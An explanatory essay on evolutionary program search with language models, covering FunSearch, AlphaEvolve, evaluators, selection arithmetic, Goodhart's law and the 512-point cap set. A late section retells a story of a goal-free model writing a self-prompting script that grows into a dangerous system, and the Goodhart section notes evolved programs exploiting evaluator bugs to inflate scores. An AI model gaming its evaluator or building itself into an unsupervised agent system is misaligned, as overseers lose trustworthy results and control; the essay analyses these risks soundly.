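# Evolutionary program search with language models: discoveries, evaluators and optimization power

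## How a language model and an evaluator search for programs

Evolutionary program search is a method for discovering algorithms and mathematical objects. A language model, which is a neural network trained on very large collections of text and code, rewrites a computer program. A separate piece of code, the evaluator, runs the new version and scores it. The search keeps the versions that score well and gives them back to the model to rewrite again. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor, also called AlphaEvolve. Both systems have improved on published results in mathematics, and AlphaEvolve has also produced code that runs in Google's data centres.

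When asked directly for a new result on an open problem, a language model of 2023 was likely to return something plausible but wrong, or something mathematicians already knew. FunSearch used a fast code-writing model of that period, Codey, without training it further on the problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think Codey knew little about those problems, and describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. The search still succeeded, so a model that cannot solve a problem when asked directly can be a useful part of a process that does. The computing power that runs the attempts, the selection that decides which attempts to build on, the model, and the people who wrote the evaluator and chose how to pose the problem could each have contributed to the result. Judging what a modest model can do in such a process requires knowing how much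 each contributed.

### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to score

The method needs problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For many optimization problems in computer science, a computer can quickly measure how good a proposed solution is, but most researchers believe that no fast procedure finds the best one.

Circle packing is the usual small example. Take a square with sides of length 1 and place 26 circles inside it, of any sizes, so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, point out that the problem has many local optima, meaning arrangements that no small adjustment improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. Checking an arrangement is trivial by comparison. It consists of 78 numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. If circle *i* has centre $C_i = (x_i,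 y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, the evaluator confirms two conditions, which *ExpEvolve* (2026) writes as

$$r_i + r_j \le \lVert C_i - C_j \rVert \quad \text{for every pair of circles,}$$

$$r_i \le \min(x_i,\; y_i,\; 1 - x_i,\; 1 - y_i) \quad \text{for every circle.}$$

The first condition rules out overlap in any of the 325 pairs of circles, and the second keeps each circle inside the square. If both hold, the score is the sum of the radii.

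An evaluator is generally a function that takes a candidate program *x*, runs it, and returns a score *s*(*x*). *EvoX* (2026) adds a second output, *a*(*x*), for other useful information, such as logs and error traces. AlphaEvolve's users write the evaluator as a Python function that returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

The score has to come in degrees. If it only separated success from failure, nearly every early candidate would fail, and a near miss would score the same as nonsense. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give MAX-SAT, which asks for a way to satisfy as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, as a problem with a good score, the number of satisfied clauses. Theorem proving, their contrasting example, was outside FunSearch's reach because nobody had an obvious way to measure how close a failed proof had come. People can sometimes repair a poor score, and doing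 so can decide whether a run makes any progress. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) worked on a problem about cylinders that all touch one another. A score that varied smoothly with the distances between the cylinders led to a faster and more successful search than a count of the touching cylinders.

Some problems have no usable evaluator. AlphaEvolve cannot work on problems that require someone to run experiments by hand, which excludes much of natural science.

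### From random mutation to language models

The evolutionary half of the method is decades old. In genetic programming, researchers keep a population of programs, alter them at random or splice two together, and build the next generation from the better ones. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, describe two obstacles that limited genetic programming. Researchers usually had to specify in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which required expertise in each new domain. Random edits to code also tend to change its behaviour drastically, whereas a small change to a numerical parameter usually has a small effect.

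They addressed this by having a language model make the edits. They tested it on a short function that adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in the function, four misnamed variables and one wrong divisor, and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. With random mutation, the chance fell exponentially as bugs were added, and in 100,000 trials it never fixed all five. A language model with 300 million parameters, small even then, did fix all five. It had learned from code changes that programmers had published on GitHub, which often involve several coordinated edits. The task is a toy problem, and such training covers mistakes like misnamed variables. Still, the result shows that a language model can contribute edits to the loop that change several things at once and leave the program working.

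### One turn of the loop

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Comments in the code mark the blocks that the system may change, and the rest stays fixed. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant.

The program database stores candidate programs with their scores and outputs. At the start of each turn, the controller draws one program from it as the parent and a few others as examples, which Novikov and colleagues call inspirations. It then builds a prompt containing the parent and examples with their scores, instructions for proposing a change, and any background the user wants to include, such as an explanation of the problem, equations, or a PDF of a relevant paper. The system can also vary the prompt's wording at random, or let the language model write additional instructions that evolve in a separate database.

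The language model in this role, called the base model from here on, outputs a proposed change. For long programs, the output consists of edit blocks that each quote some lines of the parent exactly and give their replacements. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the parent is an image classifier. The model outputs a comment that the network is rather simple, followed by edits that add layers and switch to a different training algorithm. A script applies the edits to produce a child program, the evaluator runs the child, and the database stores it with its results. The cycle then repeats, and many turns overlap because the system runs model calls and evaluations in parallel to get through as many ideas as its budget allows.

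The original AlphaEvolve used two base models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better suggestions. Their weights do not change during a run. Results from the search accumulate in the database and reach the models only through the prompt.

Evaluating a program can take far more computing than the model call that produced it. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. To avoid spending that much on broken programs, a user can set up an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests. Each new candidate starts with a small, quick test and moves on to a harder one only if it has done well enough so far. For a packing problem, the cascade might start with ten circles and later use a thousand. If the user cares about a quality that is hard to measure in code, such as a program's simplicity,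 a separate language model can grade it and add that grade to the scores.

### Keeping programs of different kinds

A search that always chooses the best program as the parent is hill-climbing. It gets stuck when that program is at a local optimum, because every small change makes it worse and the search has no other program to start from. A system also cannot rely on the language model alone to keep producing new programs. *Mutation Without Variation*, a 2026 workshop paper, studies what happens when a model mutates a program repeatedly with no selection. In one example chain, the program keeps changing for a while, then settles into a cycle of two programs, each of which the model turns back into the other.

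One defence is to give weaker programs a chance to be parents. ShinkaEvolve, an open system from the company Sakana AI, can rank programs from best (rank 1) to worst and choose the program of rank $r_i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

When α = 0, every program is equally likely to become the parent, and as α grows the rule approaches hill-climbing. With α = 1 and three programs in the pool, the best becomes the parent about 55% of the time, the second 27% and the third 18%. ShinkaEvolve also checks whether a new program nearly duplicates an existing one before evaluating it. If their code is too similar by a numerical measure, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful.

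Another defence is to split the population into islands. FunSearch starts several islands from copies of the same program and evolves them separately. Each prompt draws on a single island, and the resulting program joins that island. Every four hours, the system wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to running several small experiments at once and giving the promising ones more time. Within an island, FunSearch groups programs by their scores on each test, so programs with the same average but different strengths go into different groups. It favours high-scoring groups and, within a group, shorter programs.

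MAP-Elites maintains variety more directly, by keeping the best candidate of each kind. Mouret and Clune (2015) explain it with robots in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Suppose an engineer wants a fast robot. She draws a grid with height along one side and weight along the other, and each cell holds the fastest robot found so far of that height and weight. A new design competes only with the robot in its own cell. A slow, heavy robot therefore survives until a faster one of the same build is found, and its descendants may be faster than any robot in the neighbouring cells. For programs, the axes might be code length and running time. AlphaEvolve's database is inspired by both MAP-Elites and islands. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explicitly combines them by giving each island its own MAP-Elites grid.

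The user picks the axes of the grid, so here too a human judgement about what kinds of difference matter enters the search.

### A few turns of circle packing

The following example of a search on the 26-circle problem uses invented candidate programs, but the arithmetic for the first three is exact.

The starting program divides the square into a 6 × 6 grid and puts a circle of radius 1/12 in each of the first 26 cells. The evaluator finds no overlaps and returns 26/12, or about 2.167.

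In the first turn, the model writes a program that uses bigger circles. It places 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a 5 × 5 grid that fills the square, and puts the last circle in a gap between four of them. The centre of that gap is 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.1414 from the centres of the four circles, which leaves room for a radius of 0.0414. The program scores 2.541 and enters the database with the highest score so far.

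In the second turn this program is the parent, and the model enlarges the small circle to a radius of 0.05, which brings the sum of the radii to 2.55. But 0.1 + 0.05 is more than 0.1414, so the small circle overlaps all four neighbours and the evaluator rejects the candidate. FunSearch would discard this program. CodeEvolve gives failures a score of zero and saves the error log, so that a later prompt can include the reason for the failure.

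In the third turn, the model writes a program that no longer fixes the positions. It starts from the grid and calls a standard numerical optimizer, which adjusts all 78 numbers together subject to the two conditions. Suppose this program scores 2.62 (an illustrative number). The database will then often supply it as a parent, and most of its descendants will be refinements of an optimizer. Fixed-grid programs will no longer be competitive, although some may remain on another island.

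The developer's post *OpenEvolve* (2025) describes a real run that followed a similar course, using an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. The starting program placed circles in rings and scored about 1.87. A hexagonal arrangement reached 2.18 by generation 10, and a staggered grid reached 2.32 by generation 100. The final program called an optimizer from the scientific library SciPy and scored 2.634. AlphaEvolve had raised the best known value from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

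After 100 generations of that run, the best program still scored well below the 2.541 that anyone can get by hand with a 5 × 5 grid. Almost all of the later gain came with the call to a numerical optimizer, not from the model's geometric ideas. Before that, when progress stalled, the developer had started a second phase with a larger population, one more island, and a prompt that suggested optimization techniques. The run therefore shows that the loop can reach a near-record packing, but not that it would have found the optimizer without the hint.

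### What the evolving program is asked to do

The same problem can enter the loop in quite different forms, and the user has to choose one.

The simplest option is to evolve the object directly. A candidate is then the list of 78 numbers, and the model edits the numbers. A second option is to evolve a program that constructs the object, as the grid programs above do. FunSearch does this, usually inside a skeleton that a person wrote. The skeleton might be a greedy procedure that adds one element at a time, and the model rewrites only the function that chooses the next element.

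To find a packing or a graph, a system can search for a program that generates it. Georgiev and colleagues argue that many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the many messy objects on which an ordinary local search gets stuck often do not, so searching among short programs helps avoid them. For example, a few lines of code generate a set of more than 200,000 vectors that FunSearch found. Program search also needs far fewer candidates than local search, which is necessary because one call to a language model takes vastly more computation than adding an edge to a graph and checking the result.

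Constructor programs are at a disadvantage when a check takes a fraction of a millisecond, because a conventional numerical search can try millions of objects in the time the model takes to write a few programs. Even if the model's programs are clever, they may not make up for that difference. Search mode gets around this by evolving programs that are themselves search procedures. Each has a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds in the experiments of Georgiev and colleagues or 1,000 seconds in the AlphaEvolve white paper. The evaluator runs the procedure for that long and scores it by the best object it finds.

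If one packing takes a tenth of a millisecond to check (again an illustrative figure), a procedure can check a million of them in 100 seconds. Once the model has written the procedure, the rest is inexpensive arithmetic on ordinary processors. *EvoAlloc* (2026) prints an evolved circle-packing program that works this way. The program starts from five different layouts, including a hexagonal one and a set of concentric rings, and runs up to 35,000 steps of simulated annealing on each, for a total of up to 175,000. Simulated annealing makes random moves and sometimes accepts a bad one to escape a local optimum. The program then polishes each result and returns the best of the five packings.

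AlphaEvolve can give each new procedure the best object found so far and score the procedure on how much it improves that object. This favours procedures that make large, rough gains early in a run and ones that fine-tune later. The final object often comes from a chain of procedures, none of which could have produced it alone. The procedures may be hard to interpret, but they produce an ordinary mathematical object that anyone can check.

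In generalizer mode, the candidate has to produce a good object for any size *n*, and the evaluator scores it over a range of sizes. In circle packing, one program would have to pack 26, 27 or 500 circles equally well. Researchers hope the model will notice a pattern in the good solutions for small *n* and turn it into a general construction. Georgiev and colleagues got better generalization when they showed the system less data, only the best solutions for small *n*. The evaluator can test only finitely many sizes, so a construction that passes still needs a proof before mathematicians can rely on it for every *n*.

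The best form of program depends on the problem. Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructor programs suit problems whose solutions are highly symmetric and that search procedures suit the rest. Georgiev and colleagues report much better results from prompting for a search procedure than from asking for the construction directly. People can also shrink the problem before the search begins. Once the centres of the 26 circles are fixed, finding the best radii is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. In one version of the task in *ExpEvolve*, candidate programs therefore propose only the centres, which make up two-thirds of the unknowns, and a solver supplies the radii.

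### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve compared

Novikov and colleagues set the two systems side by side. The comparison is Google DeepMind's own and describes typical behaviour, not hard limits.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function | a whole code file |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
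| Time for one evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Context in the prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, results, instructions, background |
| Scores | one | one or several |

A typical FunSearch experiment drew about a million samples from the model, using 15 workers to generate them and 150 processors to evaluate them. Each prompt held two earlier programs in ascending order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by the empty header of version 2 for the model to complete. Two examples worked better than one, and more than two added little. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also describe the problem, what experts know about it and how earlier attempts behaved. According to the same comparison, AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger base models, whereas FunSearch did not.

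The drop from millions of samples to thousands is an enormous gain in efficiency measured in model calls, but the number of samples is a misleading measure of how much searching takes place. A FunSearch program for a construction problem builds one object for each size under test, while an AlphaEvolve program in search mode may examine a million objects before it returns its best. A thousand such programs would examine a billion objects, more than FunSearch's million samples would produce. Some of the search has moved from the model's output to the evaluator's running time, which a sample count does not include.

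### Open implementations

Google DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, and outside researchers have mostly worked with similar open systems. OpenEvolve appeared in May 2025, within days of the AlphaEvolve white paper, and follows its design closely. ShinkaEvolve is designed to need fewer samples, and Lange and colleagues report that it passed AlphaEvolve's circle-packing score within 150 program evaluations. During a run, it directs more calls to the base models that have recently produced the largest improvements. CodeEvolve, from the Brazilian company Inter&Co and two universities, evolves its prompts alongside its programs and rates each prompt by the best program it has led to. Outside researchers can switch off components of these systems and measure costs, which they cannot do with AlphaEvolve.

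Most of these systems still make a single request to the model for each candidate. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces that request with an agent, a language model that works through many steps and can run code. Each island has one agent for the whole search, which designs and runs experiments on its program between official evaluations. On two algorithm-design tasks, with three different base models, this produced better programs than OpenEvolve and than the same system without experiments. It matched the final quality of the rival systems with far fewer evaluations, but at a comparable cost. The agent's experiments are also a form of trial and error, so the number of evaluations is a poor guide to how much a system like this searches, just as the number of samples is for AlphaEvolve.

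## Why repeated selection can outperform the model that makes the proposals

The base model does not change during a run, yet the final program can be far better than anything the model would write in one attempt. Part of the improvement comes from making many attempts and keeping the best, though this helps less than one might expect. Building on the best attempts can help enormously, but only on certain kinds of problem.

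### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, proposed a way to quantify how strongly a process has optimized an outcome. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best, and let *q* be the fraction that are at least as good as the one the process produced. Then

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q} \ \text{bits}.$$

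Each bit of optimization power halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are good enough, so reaching the top half takes one bit, the top quarter takes two, and a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20.

The fraction *q* depends on a baseline, which is how likely each outcome would be without the optimization. An obvious baseline for program search is what the base model writes when asked once. If someone draws *N* independent samples and keeps the best, only about one in *N* of the model's answers would be as good, so the selection provides about log₂ *N* bits. A thousand samples give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) applies the same arithmetic to hiring. Getting *k* bits of selection requires about 2^*k* candidates, so an employer who tested everyone on Earth would get no more than 34 bits.

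Sampling can also yield less than this. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied how far choosing the best of *n* samples shifts a model's distribution of answers. They measured the shift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and proved that it is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

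which comes to about 18.5 bits for a million samples. In one of their examples, a model gives a right or a wrong answer with equal probability. However large *n* becomes, the shift never exceeds one bit, because the model was already right half the time.

The same program is worth far more bits when the baseline is random text. Take a function 200 characters long, written with 64 possible symbols, so that there are 2^1200 possible texts. Suppose that 2^200 of them would score at least as well as the program the search found. Random typing would produce one of these with probability 2^−1000, which makes the result worth 1,000 bits. If the base model writes something as good once in a million samples, the result is worth only 20 bits against the model's own output. The base model supplies the other 980, because it has learned from human code what working programs look like. These figures are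 invented, but the same split applies to any result:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q_{\text{random}}} = \log_2\frac{q_{\text{model}}}{q_{\text{random}}} + \log_2\frac{1}{q_{\text{model}}}.$$

Anyone with access to the model can get those 980 bits with a single call, and the last 20 may be what separates an ordinary program from a record. Supplying 98% of the bits therefore doesn't entitle the model to 98% of the credit. Yudkowsky describes a similar effect, in which a solution that a person finds without effort hardly seems optimized at all, though a chimpanzee might never find it.

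As a commenter on the post pointed out, the measure also ignores the number of trials, so a lucky first guess and the best of a million attempts can receive the same number of bits. A fair comparison of two searches must therefore also include the search budget, including evaluator time. In search mode, a model can write, in one call, a procedure that adds about 20 bits by keeping the best of a million random packings.

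### What a search gains by keeping partial progress

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries whole combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time. Each dial takes about 50 tries on average, so the safe takes about 500.

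The argument carries over to programs. Suppose a good program requires *k* successive improvements, and the base model has probability *p* of making the next one in any attempt. An independent sample starts from nothing and has to contain all *k* improvements at once. That happens with probability *p*^*k*, so the expected number of samples is

$$\frac{1}{p^k}.$$

A loop that keeps its gains waits about 1/*p* attempts for the first improvement. It then puts the improved program in the prompt and waits another 1/*p* for the second, and so on. The expected total is

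$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p} + \dots + \frac{1}{p}}_{k \text{ times}} = \frac{k}{p}.$$

With *p* = 1/100 and *k* = 5, independent sampling needs ten billion attempts and the loop needs 500.

The finished program is a one-in-ten-billion result for the unaided model, which is about 33 bits of optimization. Taking the best of 500 independent samples gives only about 9 bits. The loop reaches 33 bits with the same number of calls because it selects five times, gaining about 6.6 bits each time, and the model works from a better program after each selection. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) makes the same point about natural selection, which is much more powerful than a filter that evaluates each option once.

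*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) describes a larger example, a lock with 23 letter wheels and one correct phrase. At one random guess per second, finding the phrase would take about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes. Adding more searchers helps random guessing only a little. A billion guesses can be expected to find a target of about six letters, and a billion searchers making a billion guesses each can be expected to find one of about twelve.

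The estimate *k*/*p* assumes that the improvements must come in a particular order. If they can come in any order, and one attempt can make several, the search is faster still. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) calculates that guessing a 20,000-letter word from a 40-letter alphabet takes roughly 400 rounds of guessing if every correct guess stays in place. The paper's formula gives about 230 attempts for the five improvements above, instead of 500.

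Keeping each improvement also makes a weak model much less of a handicap. Suppose a weaker model makes each improvement with probability 1/1,000 instead of 1/100. The loop then needs 5,000 attempts, ten times as many as before, while independent sampling needs 10^15, a hundred thousand times as many. A reasonable amount of extra computing can therefore make up for a low *p*, but not for a *p* of zero, because the search can't get past a necessary step that the model never proposes.

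Simon traces the selectivity of human problem solving to feedback on whether an attempt brings people closer to a solution and to their experience with similar problems. In evolutionary program search, the evaluator provides the feedback, and the base model's training provides most of the experience.

### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation assumes that each improvement raises the evaluator's score on its own. Suppose two of the five improvements raise the score only when they occur together. The model then has to propose both in the same attempt. If it makes the two changes independently, finding the pair takes about 10,000 attempts, and the total rises from 500 to 10,300. If all five raise the score only when they occur together, the total is back to ten billion.

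Theorists of evolutionary algorithms call this extreme case a needle in a haystack. Every candidate but one has the same score, so failed candidates give no guidance toward the best one. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) notes that no method can beat exhaustive search on this problem when the score is the only information available. A base model can still beat blind search on a real problem of this kind, but only through its prior knowledge, because selection adds nothing.

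A score that leads the search away from the best solution is worse than one that gives no information. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) discusses a simple algorithm that keeps one string of *n* bits, flips each bit with probability 1/*n*, and accepts the new string unless it scores lower. A trap function rewards this algorithm for moving away from the best string. Once the algorithm reaches the string that differs from the best one in every bit, it has to flip all the bits at once, which takes about *n*^*n* steps. For 20 bits that is about 10^26 steps, whereas random guessing would need about a million. Islands and grids of varied programs partly serve to protect against such traps.

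Even with a good score, there may be no series of small steps that leads to a better program. Arthur illustrates this with word ladders. Changing HEAD to TAIL one letter at a time takes four steps if any string of letters is allowed. If every intermediate string has to be a word, Arthur's route takes five (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), and for other pairs of words there may be no route at all. Programs face a similar restriction, because a half-finished change often makes them crash. Language models help because they can make several coordinated edits at once, as Lehman and colleagues found with their planted bugs. If a model has often seen two changes together, it might need only a few hundred attempts to make both, instead of the 10,000 it would need if it made them independently.

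The other main assumption is that the model cannot easily take all the steps at once. If each of the five improvements has a probability of 1/2, independent sampling needs 32 attempts on average and the loop needs 10, a saving that hardly justifies the extra machinery. If one trick achieves all five improvements and appears in one answer out of 200, independent sampling needs 200 attempts, fewer than the 500 needed by a loop that goes step by step. The call to a numerical optimizer in circle packing may well be such a trick. A large gain over the first answer is therefore poor evidence that evolution helped unless someone has also tried independent sampling with the same budget.

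Real searches are also unlikely to have a constant *p*, since improvements usually become harder to find. If the probability halves after each improvement, the five steps take 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 attempts, or 3,100 in total. That is still far fewer than the roughly ten trillion that independent sampling would need, but each further step takes about as many attempts as all the earlier ones combined.

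Finally, the loop has to keep its improvements. Arthur calculates an error threshold, the rate of losing correct letters above which the search becomes effectively random. A program database prevents most such losses because a bad child does not overwrite its parent. A noisy evaluator can still cause them by scoring a lucky program above a better one, which makes the lucky program the preferred parent.

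### Could a weak or goal-free model become dangerous inside a search?

Developers often judge safety by examining a model's own answers. If a model fails at a harmful task in a thousand attempts, a single request will probably fail too. Those failures are much less reassuring about a search, which can reach results the model alone would produce once in ten billion attempts. A model's lack of goals is also weak reassurance about a search, because selection can push consistently in one direction even if the model does not.

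*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story in which a user asks a text-predicting model with no wants, memory or long-term plans for a better way to get a lot of paperclips. The model replies with a short script that prompts it for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The user declines to run the script, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened otherwise. The programs begin to improve and coordinate one another until they form a dangerous system around the model, which is no smarter than before. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, and that this ability affects the world through agents.

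The story supports the claim about goal-free models better than the claim about weak ones, because Veedrac's model has better intuition than any human who has ever lived. A weak model would need selection to make up the difference, and the derivation above requires something to score partial progress. In the story, programs critique one another by querying the same model. A sceptic should mainly doubt whether those critiques would provide reliable clicks, in Simon's sense. A critic on the Alignment Forum, replying to *optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, complained that the argument rests on a high-level intuition about optimization that its supporters rarely examine in detail.

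The best reply to the risk argument is that a search optimizes only what its evaluator scores. The circle-packing evaluator scores 78 numbers, so even a perfect search would return only a perfect packing. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a search's criterion becomes "an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into satisfying it. He was discussing searches that a trained model might run internally, but the observation applies equally to a search that people build around a model, where the objective is in the evaluator's code and people can read it.

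To deliberately produce something dangerous with this kind of search, someone would have to write an evaluator that gives credit for partial progress and can run thousands of times. That would be very hard for a plan whose success depends on how people and institutions react. It would be easier for an attack on software, since a program can test how far the attack gets against a copy of the target. The reply therefore narrows the risk to domains where people can automate the scoring, but does not remove it.

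Demski's distinction between selection and control supports a related reply. A selection process can try many options and discard the failures, because only its final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, and every action counts. Evolutionary program search is selection, so its thousands of failed programs use only computing time. A system trying to cause harm in the world might be discovered after its first mistake. Success at a selection task is therefore weak evidence of ability at a control task.

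But as Demski also notes, people often use selection to design controllers, for example by training a robot's control program in a simulator. An evolved program could also become a controller once someone deploys it. Its performance would then depend on how well the simulator matched reality, because the search would have tested it only in the simulator.

Veedrac concedes that it is easier to avoid optimizing the wrong things without an agent. In the story, the user reads the script and moves on. In an evolutionary search, the evaluator executes each candidate without waiting for a person to read it, so safety during the run depends on isolating the machine that executes the code. Afterwards, people can inspect the winning program and decide whether to use it.

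### Goodhart's law

An evaluator can also score something slightly different from what its writer wanted. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For program search, the law predicts that stronger selection will widen the gap between the score and what the writer wanted.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats this as a statistical problem. Write the score as

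$$M = G + \xi,$$

where *G* is how well a candidate achieves the real goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between the two. Choosing the highest *M* favours candidates with a high *G*, but it also favours those with a high *ξ*. The balance depends largely on how often extreme discrepancies occur. The effect is weak when the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. If it follows a power law, under which they are much more common, the score and the goal can become negatively correlated at the top.

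*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows both patterns in a simulation. Each sample had a true value and an independent error, and the experimenters selected the sample with the highest sum from sets of up to 65,536. In typical samples, most of the variation came from the true value. With normally distributed errors, the winner's true value kept rising as the sets grew. With heavier-tailed errors, which have more frequent extremes, it could rise to a peak and then fall. With the most extreme error distribution they tried, selection never raised the true value much above zero.

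The gap between the score and the true value grows even in the mild case. Suppose the true value and the error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. On average, the error then makes up a fifth of the winning score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples gives an average true value of about 3.2 and an average error of about 0.8. With 65,536 samples, these rise to about 7.7 and 1.9. The score overstates the true value by more than before, but the chosen sample is still much better, so a widening gap does not by itself show that further search is harmful.

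An evaluator's errors do the most harm when they are largest for the worst candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case of this kind, in which maximizing the score minimizes the goal. A flawed evaluator could behave similarly, because a program that exploits a bug may be able to return any score, while the score of a program that solves the problem is limited by the quality of its solution. Keeping partial progress makes this worse, since a loop can build an exploit in steps just as it builds a solution. Researchers have observed such exploits in practice. An evaluator that checks the intended property exactly leaves no discrepancy to exploit, which gives mathematics an advantage over tasks where the score is a proxy for the goal.

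### Predictions

With the same base model and budget, a loop should clearly outperform independent sampling on problems where many small improvements each raise the score. The difference should be small where the model can write a strong program in one attempt, or where partial solutions do not raise the score. If loops outperform sampling by similar margins on all these problems, or do not outperform it on any of them, retained progress is a poor explanation of their success.

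A better base model should reach a given score in fewer calls, and it may make steps that a weaker model never proposes. With more compute, a weak model should catch up on some problems but stay permanently stuck on others. As improvements become rarer, each doubling of compute should raise the score less than the one before.

Even with the model and the budget held fixed, people should also sometimes be able to make a stalled search succeed by providing a smoother score, a better starting program or a hint about which technique to use. Such a change can break one improbable step into several likely ones, or supply the improbable step directly.

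Goodhart's law predicts that scores on held-out tests will lag further behind the evaluator's scores as a search continues. In the worst cases, performance on the real goal should peak and then decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures this decline as the difference between the true reward at full optimization and its highest value along the way. The same calculation would work for an evolutionary search if researchers save the intermediate programs and test them on cases the evaluator never used.

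## FunSearch's results on cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch is an early, well-documented case for checking these predictions. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported its results on four problems. They wrote most about the cap set problem, from pure mathematics, and online bin packing, a practical problem about filling containers.

### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points in an *n*-dimensional grid with no three on a line, and the cap set problem asks how large such a set can be. The grid's points are all the lists of *n* numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. Arithmetic wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line if they add up to zero in every coordinate, which happens exactly when their values in each coordinate are all the same or all different.

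For *n* = 2 the grid has nine points and 12 lines, some of which wrap around the edges. The filled points here form a cap set of size 4:

$$\begin{array}{ccc} \bullet & \bullet & \circ \\ \bullet & \bullet & \circ \\ \circ & \circ & \circ \end{array}$$

Five points are impossible. Each row can hold at most two of them, so one row would hold a single point, P. Four lines pass through P, and each can hold at most one of the other four points, so each would have to hold exactly one. But one of those lines is P's row, which holds none of them.

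Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only for dimensions one through six, where it is 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points and about seven million lines. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in that grid had 496 points.

### The skeleton and the priority function

The researchers wrote a greedy skeleton in which the model rewrites only the priority function, which takes a point and returns a number. The skeleton computes the priority of every point in the grid and adds the highest-priority point to the set. It then rules out every point that would complete a line with two points already chosen, and repeats until no points remain. The evaluator returns the size of the finished set.

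The search started from a priority function that returns zero for every point. Ties go to the point that comes first in numerical order, so this program picks exactly the points with no coordinate equal to 2, of which there are 256 in eight dimensions. The improvement from 256 to 512 came entirely from changing the order in which the same greedy procedure processes the points.

In *FunSearch* (2026), Omar Fawzi, a co-author of the original paper, calls the choice of skeleton crucial. The skeleton spares the model from rewriting routine code and guarantees that the result is a cap set whatever the priority function does. It also doesn't exclude any solution, since a function that gives high priority to the members of the best cap set would make the procedure build that set. People had already reduced the task to writing one short function.

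### The 512-point set

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Anyone can check this by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of points in the set, working out the one point that would complete a line, and confirming that it is not in the set. No published set was this large, so the model cannot have copied it from its training data. A discovery report of this kind is about the strongest evidence there is that a result is correct and new.

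The researchers also found clues to the set's structure in the winning program. If the eight coordinates are numbered from 0 to 7, a point's priority depends heavily on whether its entries match in three pairs of positions (1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5). The researchers called each match a reflection. They also noticed that the program first picked 128 points with no zeros, then 256 with four nonzero entries, and finally 128 with five.

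The first group contains every point without zeros that has at least two reflections. For example, (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1) belongs to it because, counting from 0, positions 1 and 7 match and so do 2 and 6. The other groups need extra conditions on where the zeros fall, which the researchers worked out by further analysis. The result was a short explicit construction of all 512 points. It resembled the construction of the Hill cap, the optimal set of 112 points in six dimensions, which dates from 1973.

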